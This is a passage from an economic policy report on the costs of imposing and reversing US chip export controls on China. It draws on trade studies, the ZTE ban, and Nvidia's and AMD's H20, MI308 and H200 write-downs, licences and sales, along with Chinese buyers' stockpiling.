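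More detailed data on which customers suppliers dropped could help show why they dropped them. If suppliers feared resale, they should have dropped mainly distributors and companies that did business with the listed customer. If they feared later rules, they should have dropped the customers most similar to those BIS had already listed, even those with no link to the listed customer.

### Trade that moved to other countries

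*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies four rounds of tighter US export controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly trade data on 32 kinds of chips, equipment and materials from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. US chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent, about as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7 per cent. The trade categories combine controlled chips with ordinary ones, so sales of controlled chips probably fell much further.

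Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. US equipment exports did not fall significantly, so Chinese factories were probably not just replacing American machines. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that China was adjusting to the possibility of tighter restrictions. If so, the US rules led Chinese companies to buy early from countries that had not yet restricted sales.

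A boom in Chinese factory building would also explain both results, because it would have increased purchases from every country while the US export controls cancelled out the increase for American sellers. The study adjusts for China's overall demand and for world demand for each product, but not for a rise in Chinese demand for equipment specifically.

Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, matched US control codes to detailed Korean trade categories and found that Korean chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7 per cent after October 2022. Memory chip exports fell by 31.9 per cent. Their quantity hardly changed, but their average price fell by 34.6 per cent, which suggests that Korean companies switched to cheaper chips. Tightening the controls in 2020 and 2023 had no significant effect on chip exports as a whole.

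Kim and Cho could not find direct matches for the codes that cover the most advanced chips and used related ones instead, so their results apply more to memory than to AI processors. Their study shares the weakness of the European study, because a slump in Chinese demand for memory alone would look like an effect of the controls.

Both studies cover only cases in which the United States tightened its export controls, so they can show that trade moved when this happened, but not whether it would move back if the controls were loosened.

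### What happened to Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The fall in revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five. Listing had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts.

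The solvency result is partly due to the sample, which includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing and so omits any that collapsed sooner. The five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, when the list was much shorter, and may not apply to companies added later.

The losses are surprisingly large given that Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, with no significant fall in their total number of suppliers. The new suppliers' parts may have been worse. Customers may also have avoided companies under US restrictions, which Albertson and colleagues suggest as one reason for the fall in revenue.

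BIS later removed a few of the companies from the list, but this study continues to count them as listed, to capture "the lasting stigma". That may be realistic, but it assumes that the effects of being listed persist after removal, which a study of reversal would test.

In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. By comparing goods under the rule with goods that narrowly fell outside it, they found that affected Chinese companies increased R&D spending by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent. A company that has paid to develop a substitute keeps that knowledge when the restriction ends, so an American supplier that returns will face a new competitor.

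### Research spending in a model and in company accounts

Industry groups often argue that lost sales to China will reduce American R&D. Two Washington think tanks have reached apparently opposite conclusions about this.

*Decoupling Risks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), models a hypothetical ban on all sales by American chip companies to China. In the first year, the companies would lose $77 billion of their $318 billion in revenue and cut R&D spending by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. After ten years, annual R&D spending would be about $17 billion lower than without the ban. These estimates are based on the assumptions that companies spend a fixed share of revenue on R&D and that foreign rivals take over all the lost sales.

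*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies over the two years before and after a restriction. It classifies companies as affected or unaffected based on what their managers told investors. After the US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, spending rose by about 30 per cent in both groups. After the controls of October 2022, it rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and by 27 per cent at the others.

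The extra growth cannot simply be attributed to the October 2022 controls. They covered chips for AI data centres and the tools to make them, so the affected companies were also those that gained most from the AI boom, which CSIS gives as one possible explanation for the growth. The sample also includes only companies in a leading share index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had shrunk too much to be included by then.

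Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the restriction. ITIF also models a milder case in which American companies lose 10 per cent of their Chinese sales, which reduces R&D by $1.4 billion, or 2.4 per cent. A loss that small would be undetectable among companies whose R&D was growing by 68 per cent. CSIS's findings therefore do not refute ITIF's method, but they suggest that the restrictions in force up to 2024 did little harm to research at leading companies.

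The two studies also cover different periods. Managers had probably committed to many of their 2023 projects before the October 2022 controls, and companies with large profits can keep paying for research while sales fall, so two years may be too short for harm to appear. ITIF's ten-year projection allows more time but assumes that companies never find other buyers. Crosignani and colleagues' results support that assumption for the average supplier over three years. But the assumption fits AI chips poorly as long as demand exceeds supply, because chipmakers can then sell to other buyers.

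ITIF's model could not show a cost of reversal even if one existed, because it assumes that R&D falls in proportion to lost revenue. Under that assumption, a market that is closed every other year costs exactly half as much as one that is always closed. The model leaves out unsold stock, idle teams and the cost of developing products that companies can no longer sell. CSIS's data end before the sharpest changes in chip policy, so they do not measure the effects of reversal either.

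### The ZTE ban and its reversal

The US government imposed and then lifted a damaging technology ban well before the H20 dispute. In March 2016, BIS put ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List for selling American technology to Iran. Later that month, BIS issued a temporary licence allowing the trade to continue. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017, and BIS agreed to suspend a seven-year ban on exports to the company as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

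On 16 April 2018, BIS banned American exports to ZTE after finding that the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE could not make its products without American parts, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted in the meantime to restore it, but the provision did not become law.

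The ban on sales to ZTE and its reversal both affected American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which made optical components and earned about 30 per cent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, lost more than a third of its market value on the day of the ban. The ban lasted three months instead of the planned seven years, but some suppliers may already have cancelled production or laid off workers that spring.

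Crosignani and colleagues' data do not cover the ban on ZTE, because BIS imposed it through an order against the company instead of adding ZTE to one of the three lists. An event study of ZTE's suppliers could compare their losses in April with their later gains. Choosing dates for the gains would be difficult, because the good news arrived in stages between May and July, during wider trade talks with China.

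### How to test for a cost of reversal

The H20 decisions of 2025 allow a similar comparison for AI chips. If investors had cared only about whether the chip was legal to sell, lifting the ban should have restored the market value that the ban destroyed, except for the value of three months of missed sales. Any further shortfall could be a cost of reversal, because investors had learned that permission to sell might not last.

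A researcher could measure how much each company depended on sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, and then estimate how many dollars of market value it lost in April and gained in July for each dollar of those sales:

cost of reversal = loss at the ban − gain at the lifting − profit missed in between

Nvidia's shares fell by almost 7 per cent after it disclosed the export ban and a related charge, according to Fortune (2025), while AMD fell by 7.6 per cent, the memory maker SK Hynix by 3.9 per cent and TSMC by 2.5 per cent. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to resume AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia and AMD both jumped when the government lifted the ban. Nvidia gained about 4 per cent that day. It regained more of its loss than these percentages suggest, because it was worth about $2.7 trillion before the ban and about $4 trillion before the ban was lifted. In dollars, it lost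 about $190 billion and regained about $160 billion.

Even the remaining $30 billion may not be a cost of reversal, because investors may have expected the curbs to be lifted, in which case part of the gain came before July. UBS's *What a partial rollback on China H20 chip curbs means* attributes the muted reaction of technology shares in North Asia partly to such expectations. If investors had already put the chance of a lifting at 40 per cent, the July rise would reflect only 60 per cent of the full gain. The full gain would then be about $270 billion, more than the April loss, so the estimated cost of reversal would be negative.

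Kovács and Szunomár's *A technológiai háború nyertesei és vesztesei* illustrates how much investors' expectations can hide a policy's effect on share prices. It examines share prices at five stages in the passage of the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, and finds a clear reaction to only two. Chip shares rose when congressional leaders announced their strategy for passing the law and fell when the president signed it.

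Lifting the restriction in July also did not restore the conditions of early April. Nvidia had been assured that it would receive licences, the 15 per cent fee followed in August, and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Investors who foresaw any of this would have valued the July news less because they would have expected the restriction to continue in another form.

Tariffs make the April estimate even harder. On 9 April, six days before Nvidia disclosed the ban, the government suspended many of its new tariffs. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) found that the average American share in its sample rose by 8.3 per cent that day, more than Nvidia lost over the H20. Technology shares, which had fallen most because of the tariffs, gained most from the suspension. The 30-day window that Crosignani and colleagues use would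 include the tariff announcement, the suspension and the May truce with China. A window of a day or two would avoid most of this, but Nvidia's shares often move by 3 per cent in a day, and there are too few other exposed companies to average out these movements.

The tariff study is the closest published work to this test, but it compares industries and does not cover export controls. No study appears to have compared the H20 ban with its lifting. Even recent work tends to examine only the tightening of controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), for example, tracks software activity around the CHIPS Act and three US policy changes that tightened export controls.

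Share prices also cannot show whether customers come back after a control is lifted. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they do, based on the tin trade. A US rule on minerals from conflict zones had tied Congolese exporters to a narrow group of buyers. The United States suspended the rule in 2017, but these ties lasted until 2019, when the Huawei listing led Chinese manufacturers to stock up on tin from any source. If chip buyers behave similarly, lost customers would explain part of the shortfall in share prices after a control is lifted, and researchers would need sales data to separate this effect from investors' doubts about the rule.

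Company accounts are too infrequent for the H20 test, since only one quarter passed between the April and July decisions. Statements to investors may work better. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) describes a project that uses language models to extract data from about 1.2 million earnings calls and analyst reports, including whether a policy led a company to invest more or less. Researchers could use such data to check whether companies that cut their plans after April restored them after July.

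BIS's lists may provide a better test than the H20 of whether suppliers respond to a current restriction or fear future ones, because the lists contain many more cases. Crosignani and colleagues recorded when BIS added and removed Chinese organisations, but estimated only the effect of additions. BIS removes a buyer from the Unverified List after completing its checks, usually for reasons unrelated to the supplier's business. If suppliers then returned to that buyer and to the other Chinese customers they had dropped, they were probably responding to the restriction. If they stayed away, they may have feared the next listing, although lost customers and closed sales offices could also have kept them away.

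## What chip sellers' accounts show

Nvidia's accounts show what it sold before the ban, how much inventory it wrote off, and what it sold once the market reopened, none of which can be learned from share prices. US licensing records show how many chips sellers asked to ship. With both sources, we can follow the H20 through one cycle of closing and reopening, and the H200 through most of another.

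### How an order becomes a loss

Nvidia and AMD order wafers, memory and packaging months before they sell a chip, often under contracts they cannot cancel. Accounting rules require a company to value unsold stock at what it cost or what it will probably sell for, whichever is lower. A ban that removes the only buyers can reduce that value to zero. The company must also record the expected loss on parts it has committed to buy but not yet received. It records both losses as soon as it knows about the ban.

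Suppose a chip designer holds chips that cost $2 billion and has promised to buy another $3 billion of parts. A ban then stops it from selling the chips, though it can use $1 billion of the parts in another product. It immediately records a $4 billion charge. If the government lifts the ban three months later, US accounting rules do not let the designer write the chips' value back up. The benefit appears in its accounts only when it sells the chips, and those sales look like almost pure profit because the chips' cost has already been charged.

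### The H20 through one cycle

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. A week later, Lim (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. In May the company booked a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase obligations (Nvidia, 2025). The charge was lower than expected because Nvidia had reused about $1 billion of materials (Fortune, 2025).

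| H20 item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales from late January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6bn |
| Charge expected in mid-April | $5.5bn |
| Charge booked for the quarter to 27 April | $4.5bn |
| Orders Nvidia could not ship in that quarter | $2.5bn |
| Further sales it expected to lose by late July | $8bn |
| Part of the charge it later reversed | $0.18bn |
| Sales in the quarter to 26 October 2025, after the reopening | About $0.05bn |

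If the stock Nvidia wrote down was roughly what the lost orders needed, the ban cost it about $10.5 billion, the same amount as the lost sales. Of this, $4.5 billion was money already committed to chips it could no longer sell, and $6 billion was profit it would have made on them. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to the lost sales, for a total of $15 billion, would count the stock twice, because Nvidia had to spend that money on chips and parts to earn the sales.

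The $6 billion is mostly a cost of restriction, because Nvidia would also have earned no profit in China under a steady ban. The $4.5 billion is a cost of reversal, because under a steady ban Nvidia would never have made the H20. This is the chip industry's clearest figure for such a cost, but it excludes whatever Nvidia spent designing the H20, which its accounts do not separate from other research.

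Advance notice would have avoided much of the charge. On its May call, Nvidia complained that the new rule gave it no grace period to sell its stock (AllMind, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). On Nvidia's forecasts, a delay until late July would have let it ship all $10.5 billion of orders. But analysts cited by Lim estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion of H20s to China in all of 2024, so the delay would have given Chinese buyers nearly another year's supply. A government that had decided the chip was dangerous could hardly have accepted such a delay.

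Nvidia probably still made money on the H20. It sold about $12 billion of the chips in 2024 and $4.6 billion in early 2025. At a margin of 50 per cent, which is low for Nvidia, those sales would have produced $8.3 billion of gross profit, almost twice the charge. A chip designer could reasonably decide from this record to build another chip to fit the limits, provided that it expected at least a year of sales before the next ban.

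The reopening in July 2025 brought back very little trade. VectorShift, a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call, puts H20 sales in the quarter to October at about $50 million. Large orders never arrived, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Its weekly sales of the chip were less than 1 per cent of what they had been before the ban. Beijing was discouraging purchases at the time, so although the low sales look like hysteresis, they are a poor test of it.

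### AMD recovered more of its loss

AMD's MI308 came under the same licence requirement. AMD told investors in April 2025 to expect a charge of up to $800 million, and booked about that much in the quarter to June. Each company's charge equalled about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia's gross margin fell to about 61 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent without the charge. Nvidia remained very profitable, but AMD, which had thinner margins, made an operating loss in the quarter to June.

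AMD later recovered about 45 per cent of its write-down, while Nvidia recovered 4 per cent. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China under licence and reversed about $360 million of its charge, according to its results. Beijing had publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's H20, which may explain why Chinese customers resumed buying the MI308 but not the H20.

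AMD's experience suggests that a charge booked on the day of a ban can greatly overstate what the company eventually loses. When the government closed the market, AMD declared its inventory nearly worthless. The government later reopened the market, and customers bought much of that inventory. AMD still lost about $440 million, and its sales were delayed.

Even Nvidia found another buyer, selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. In its results for the quarter to July 2025, it attributed the $180 million reversal to that sale. Three months earlier, it had told investors that the chip had no market outside China. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, explained the reasoning behind that statement to Fortune, saying that customers who could buy something better would do so and that selling H20s at a deep discount might take sales from Nvidia's stronger chips.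 That is a good argument about most customers, but this one bought H20s anyway.

### Stopping and restarting production

Nvidia first planned to serve the reopened Chinese market from existing stock, but Reuters reported in late July 2025 that the company had ordered 300,000 more H20 chips from TSMC. By late August, about a month later, Nvidia had told suppliers including Samsung and the packaging company Amkor to stop work on the chip, according to the technology news site The Information.

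Nvidia's accounts show no sign of a second large write-down after the second stop. In the quarter to October 2025, the company set aside $378 million for unsaleable stock across all products, compared with $322 million a year earlier (Game Industry Library, 2025, summarising Nvidia's quarterly filing). Provisions for the first nine months of the fiscal year came to $3.6 billion, up from $876 million in the same period a year earlier, so nearly all the damage dates from the first ban.

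This fits the prediction that companies limit their exposure once they learn that a rule may not last. Another explanation is that Nvidia had already written off most of its H20s and could not write them off again. The provisions may also leave out losses on parts that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received. Still, if the August stop had cost nearly as much as the April ban, the loss would appear somewhere in these numbers.

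Suppliers have disclosed much less. On TSMC's July 2025 earnings call, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, welcomed the H20's return but said it was too early to add the chip to the company's forecast. Samsung attributed inventory write-downs at its contract chipmaking business in the second quarter of 2025 partly to US limits on AI chips for China. Neither company's accounts separate the effect of the ban from the effect of lifting it.

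Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, estimated in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would reduce its revenue by $600 million in the following fiscal year. The government soon suspended the rule, which allowed Applied to take those orders again. Its loss was probably closer to the effect of a few weeks' delay than to $600 million. Anyone collecting company estimates of the cost of export controls should check whether each rule stayed in force long enough for the estimate to apply.

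### From licences to sales of the H200

An unusual amount of information about H200 licences is public because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records. The committee's release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), shows that 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved by 11 May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News reports that the approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the approvals began in December 2025, a month before BIS formally adopted case-by-case review, and the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped".

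Deliveries came months later. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives that revenue as $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), citing the company's earnings call, reports that they rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, which ended on 25 October.

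The two quarters total less than $3.3 billion. If an H200 sells for about $25,000, that is at most about 130,000 chips, or 15 per cent of the number approved. This conflicts with AsiaOne's report, citing Reuters, of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia or some company outside China still owned most of those.

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data centre compute revenue from China even though it had already begun delivering H200s there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and Chinese sales accounted for less than a third of the difference.

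Nvidia may have left China out of its forecast because it had stopped treating a licence as a reason to expect income. Companies normally forecast sales they have permission to make and have started making, so this would be a real effect of repeated reversals. But executives also prefer forecasts they can beat, and they lose nothing by leaving out an uncertain market. Nvidia's orders from its suppliers for the Chinese market would be better evidence of what it expected, but it does not publish them.

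### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Several possible causes came within about two weeks of each other:

- Early in November, Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports.
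- On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president and chief executive, after allegations involving an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the US is investigating over diverted chips.
- On 16 November, the US government released its rule on remote access and on chip exports to five more countries.
- On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls.

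Taken alone, the new rule is the weakest of these explanations, because it left the H200 approvals in force. It may have mattered indirectly, if Nvidia took it as a sign that Washington's attitude was hardening. Beijing's limits explain why Nvidia might have had little left to deliver, but not why it announced a halt instead of reporting low sales. The investigation and the change of leadership gave Nvidia its own reasons to avoid sales that were legal but politically awkward.

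The date on which shipments stopped would help identify the cause. If they ended before 12 November, Huang's resignation was not the cause, and if they ended before the rule became known, the rule was not the cause either. AMD is another useful comparison because it held approvals for the roughly comparable MI325X under the same policy but had no change of chief executive. If AMD kept shipping, Nvidia probably stopped for reasons specific to Nvidia. AMD's statement to ABC News covers only its compliance with the law, not whether it kept shipping.

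Until such facts appear, the halt should not be counted as a cost of US policy reversals. It did not reverse a US rule. It means that companies can withdraw from a market while they still have permission to sell there, perhaps because they doubt the permission. A researcher who used the Federal Register to date the market's closure would miss such a withdrawal.

The new committee is a more lasting change. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams will report to it directly, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology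 research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the arrangement could lead Nvidia to restrict itself. The committee may well refuse sales that the law allows, because directors would have to answer for it if a shipment went wrong. Any strict rule would cause some of that caution, but some also comes from not knowing how officials will later judge a sale that was legal when Nvidia made it.

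### Whether other customers took up the capacity

Nvidia reported that its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that its data centre revenue was 110 per cent higher. Licensed sales to China made up 2 per cent of total revenue, and without them growth would have been 99 per cent. The H20 charge, which had been the largest visible loss from any chip rule, equals about three and a half days of that quarter's revenue.

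Growth on this scale shows that Nvidia could afford the losses, but they may still have been large, because the company might have grown even faster with a reliable Chinese market. That depends on what limited its sales. If customers elsewhere were waiting for every chip that TSMC could make, Nvidia used the wafers it didn't need for China to make chips for them, and the lost Chinese sales cost it little.

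In the quarter after the April 2025 ban, H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion to about $650 million, yet Nvidia's total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from everything else grew by about 17 per cent, more than replacing the lost H20 sales. Some of this growth would have happened anyway. But according to VectorShift, Nvidia described its cloud customers as sold out that November, and listed power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. In such a market, other customers soon take up the capacity that one customer gives up, though Nvidia could not reassign capacity it had already used to make finished H20s.

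Nvidia's orders to suppliers also grew throughout a year of rule changes.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Supply commitments | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $50.3bn | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $95.2bn | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $119bn | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $279bn | 2.9 |

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the figure had reached $390 billion by October 2026, if that total covers the same kinds of commitment. Nvidia attributes the growth to expected demand, and the jump in the summer of 2026 mainly to memory. These totals show no sign that unsettled export rules made Nvidia pause. Investment theory predicts that a company won't pause if it would lose a lot of income by waiting, so the lack of a pause is weak evidence of whether the uncertainty was expensive.

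The type of parts Nvidia bought may matter more than the amount. Memory can go into many products, so it can keep some value even if one chip is banned, just as Nvidia saved about $1 billion of H20 materials by using them elsewhere. A fall in demand for AI chips as a whole would be much more dangerous. Of the $279 billion, $267 billion falls due by about January 2029, and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that some supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Chip rules have rarely lasted a year, so a company that has to order this far ahead cannot adjust to each one. Its safest course is to order parts it can use whatever the rule turns out to be.

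### Firms without Nvidia's cushion

Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and securities in July 2026, about twelve times the H20 charge, and it could move factory capacity to other products. A smaller company may be unable to cover its losses or shift production in this way. Acacia Communications earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from ZTE when the 2018 ban began, and it had no other customer of that size. By comparison, Chinese buyers accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the fiscal year before the H20 ban.

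The sellers most exposed to policy reversals are likely to be suppliers with one specialised product and few customers, such as a maker of parts for a chip designed for China. If Nvidia stops making the chip, the supplier loses its orders and has no obvious use for its spare capacity. The loss may not appear in any public accounts if the supplier is private, or may be reported only as weak demand.

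Nvidia also says that many AI cloud firms and model developers, including some of its customers, are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of lease obligations for some of the cloud firms. If such a firm lost its tenants because of a rule change and defaulted, Nvidia would bear part of the loss. The filing does not disclose how much of that business is in countries that the November 2026 rule affects.

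### How far to trust the companies

Sellers want looser rules, which gives them a reason to stress their losses. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and argued in April 2026 that giving it up would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The $50 billion is an estimate of the sales Nvidia would make if both governments let it sell its best chips freely, so it concerns the cost of restriction, and no outsider can check it.

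The same companies have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors. Kress described the month of the halt as business as usual. A listener could conclude from one speech that the controls were ruining the company and from another that they hardly mattered.

Charges and reported sales are more trustworthy than either kind of statement, because auditors review them and investors can sue over false ones. Managers still choose when to declare stock worthless, and a large write-down now makes later sales of that stock look more profitable. Nvidia booked a $4.5 billion charge six weeks after estimating $5.5 billion, which gives some idea of how rough first estimates are. Lost-sales figures, such as the $8 billion Nvidia expected to lose in the summer of 2025, depend on the company's judgement alone.

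The licensing records have a different bias. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act and published the records to criticise the sales, and his committee chose to highlight applications that involved possible smuggling fronts. However, the chip counts come from BIS, and a BIS spokesperson quoted by ABC News defended the licensing policy without disputing the counts.

These sources don't record products that a company decided not to make. If Nvidia considered another chip for China after April 2025 and dropped it because the limits might change again, that decision produced no write-down, cancelled order or licence application. Investment theory suggests that frequent reversals do much of their damage through decisions of this kind. The H20 charge can be measured because Nvidia still trusted the rule to last when it placed the orders.

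## How chip buyers and data centre operators respond

Chip buyers can protect themselves against a rule change in ways that sellers cannot, by buying early, switching to a domestic supplier or renting chips in another country. These precautions cost money even if the rule never changes, and in that case the whole expense is a cost of policy reversals.

### When buying early pays

Suppose a Chinese AI developer will need another chip in a year. It can buy the chip now for $25,000 and store it, or wait and risk a ban. If the market stays open, the same chip will cost only $17,500 next year because newer ones will have come out. Buying early would then cost the developer an extra $10,000: $7,500 from the fall in price, $2,000 in finance at 8 per cent, and $500 in storage and insurance.

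If a ban comes first, the developer has to buy from unofficial sellers. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a Chinese university's procurement notice from October 2026 that priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. At that price, the developer would pay $47,500 more than in an open market. Buying early pays if

chance of a ban × $47,500 > $10,000,

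which means a chance above 21 per cent.

Goods that age slowly are worth stockpiling even when the risk of a ban is lower. In the next table, only the ageing rate changes. The figures are illustrative and based on a ban raising the cost of any $25,000 purchase to $65,000. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

| Purchase | Value lost to ageing in a year | Cost of buying a year early | Chance of a ban that justifies it |
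|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 30% | $10,000 | 21% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 10% | $5,000 | 12% |
| Chipmaking machine | 5% | $3,750 | 9% |

A developer short of compute would run the chip immediately instead of storing it. If a year's use earns more than the $10,000, the developer should buy now even if it sees no risk of a ban. Such a purchase is ordinary demand, but analysts cannot tell it from stockpiling using purchase figures alone.

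### What importers do before a decision

The best evidence on stockpiling comes from the 1990s, when Congress voted each year on whether Chinese goods would keep their low US tariffs. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports rose before the decision and fell once Congress had renewed the low rates. The swing from peak to trough was 62 per cent of the possible tariff increase, so imports of a product facing a 30-point increase would swing by roughly 19 per cent. Importers behaved as though the low rates had only a 3.2 per cent chance of ending in an average year.

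That risk is far too small to justify storing goods for a year. With a possible increase of 27 points, the expected saving is 0.9 per cent of the goods' value, which covers about a month of storage at 10 per cent a year. Importers could still profit by bringing orders forward a few weeks, because they knew roughly when the decision would come. Most changes in chip rules have come with little or no notice, so a chip buyer has to hold stock for longer, which is worthwhile only if the risk is larger.

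The tariff increase never happened, so this stockpiling was entirely a cost of reversal. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessandria and colleagues (2019) found that importers stockpiled more of the goods that were easier to store. The expense of stockpiling also made companies less willing to enter markets with uncertain tariffs.

When a restriction does arrive, some of the same behaviour is a response to the restriction itself. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, studied the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which came about a year after the government opened its investigations. During that year, American companies began to increase their imports and inventories. They also bought from more countries, including some that the tariffs would not affect.

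A short-lived measure can have lasting effects. American imports reached a record $419 billion in March 2025, just before a large package of tariffs. In a model by the economist Junyuan Chen, a tariff of similar size lasting only one month still causes a sharp fall in imports, because traders with enough stock stop ordering. The losses then build up gradually after the tariff ends.

A Federal Reserve (2025) note found that the March import surge was especially strong in goods from the euro area and Taiwan. Taiwan makes many of the servers that American data centres use, so the AI boom, rather than a rush to beat the tariffs, may have caused part of its surge.

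There is little sign that tariffs have since held back American data centres, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) found that the 2025 increases fell mainly on consumer goods and largely spared capital goods, which include servers. They estimate that US imports would have fallen by 10 per cent without that year's investment boom. They studied tariffs that took effect, so their results cannot show whether the threat of losing the data centre exception has delayed any projects.

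### Chinese purchases before new controls

Chinese companies have repeatedly placed large orders when they expected tighter rules. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, of which about $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 controls then covered the main chip they had ordered, so ordering early helped only if the chips arrived before the ban.

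The H20 gives a better measure, because Nvidia reported what it had delivered. In the ten weeks or so before the April 2025 ban, weekly H20 sales were nearly double the estimated average for 2024. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was only about a third above its average for the previous fiscal year. The faster growth in China may have come from buyers who feared a ban, or from the many companies that suddenly needed chips to run a very popular model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January.

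The 1990s tariff votes suggest a way to distinguish stockpiling from growing demand. Stockpilers buy less after the decision because they already have what they need, whereas buyers with growing demand keep buying. This test doesn't work for the H20 because the ban stopped all sales. Orders stayed tiny after sales reopened in July, which could mean that buyers had already stockpiled enough, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases.

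The evidence of stockpiling is stronger for memory, which is cheaper to hold. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory before expected US controls, which came that December. Chinese buyers accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. China's extra purchases of chipmaking machines from countries other than the United States are also consistent with stockpiling, but they are weaker evidence because a boom in factory building could also explain them.

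More recently, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Together the cards have a list price above $35 billion, almost three times Nvidia's estimated H20 sales in 2024. They are weaker than the H200 but comply with US export rules. The companies may fear that these cards will be the next to need a licence, or may just need a lot of computing power and have no better legal way to get it. The delivery dates would help show which, because a company worried about a ban would pay extra to receive the cards sooner.

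### The chips in Hong Kong

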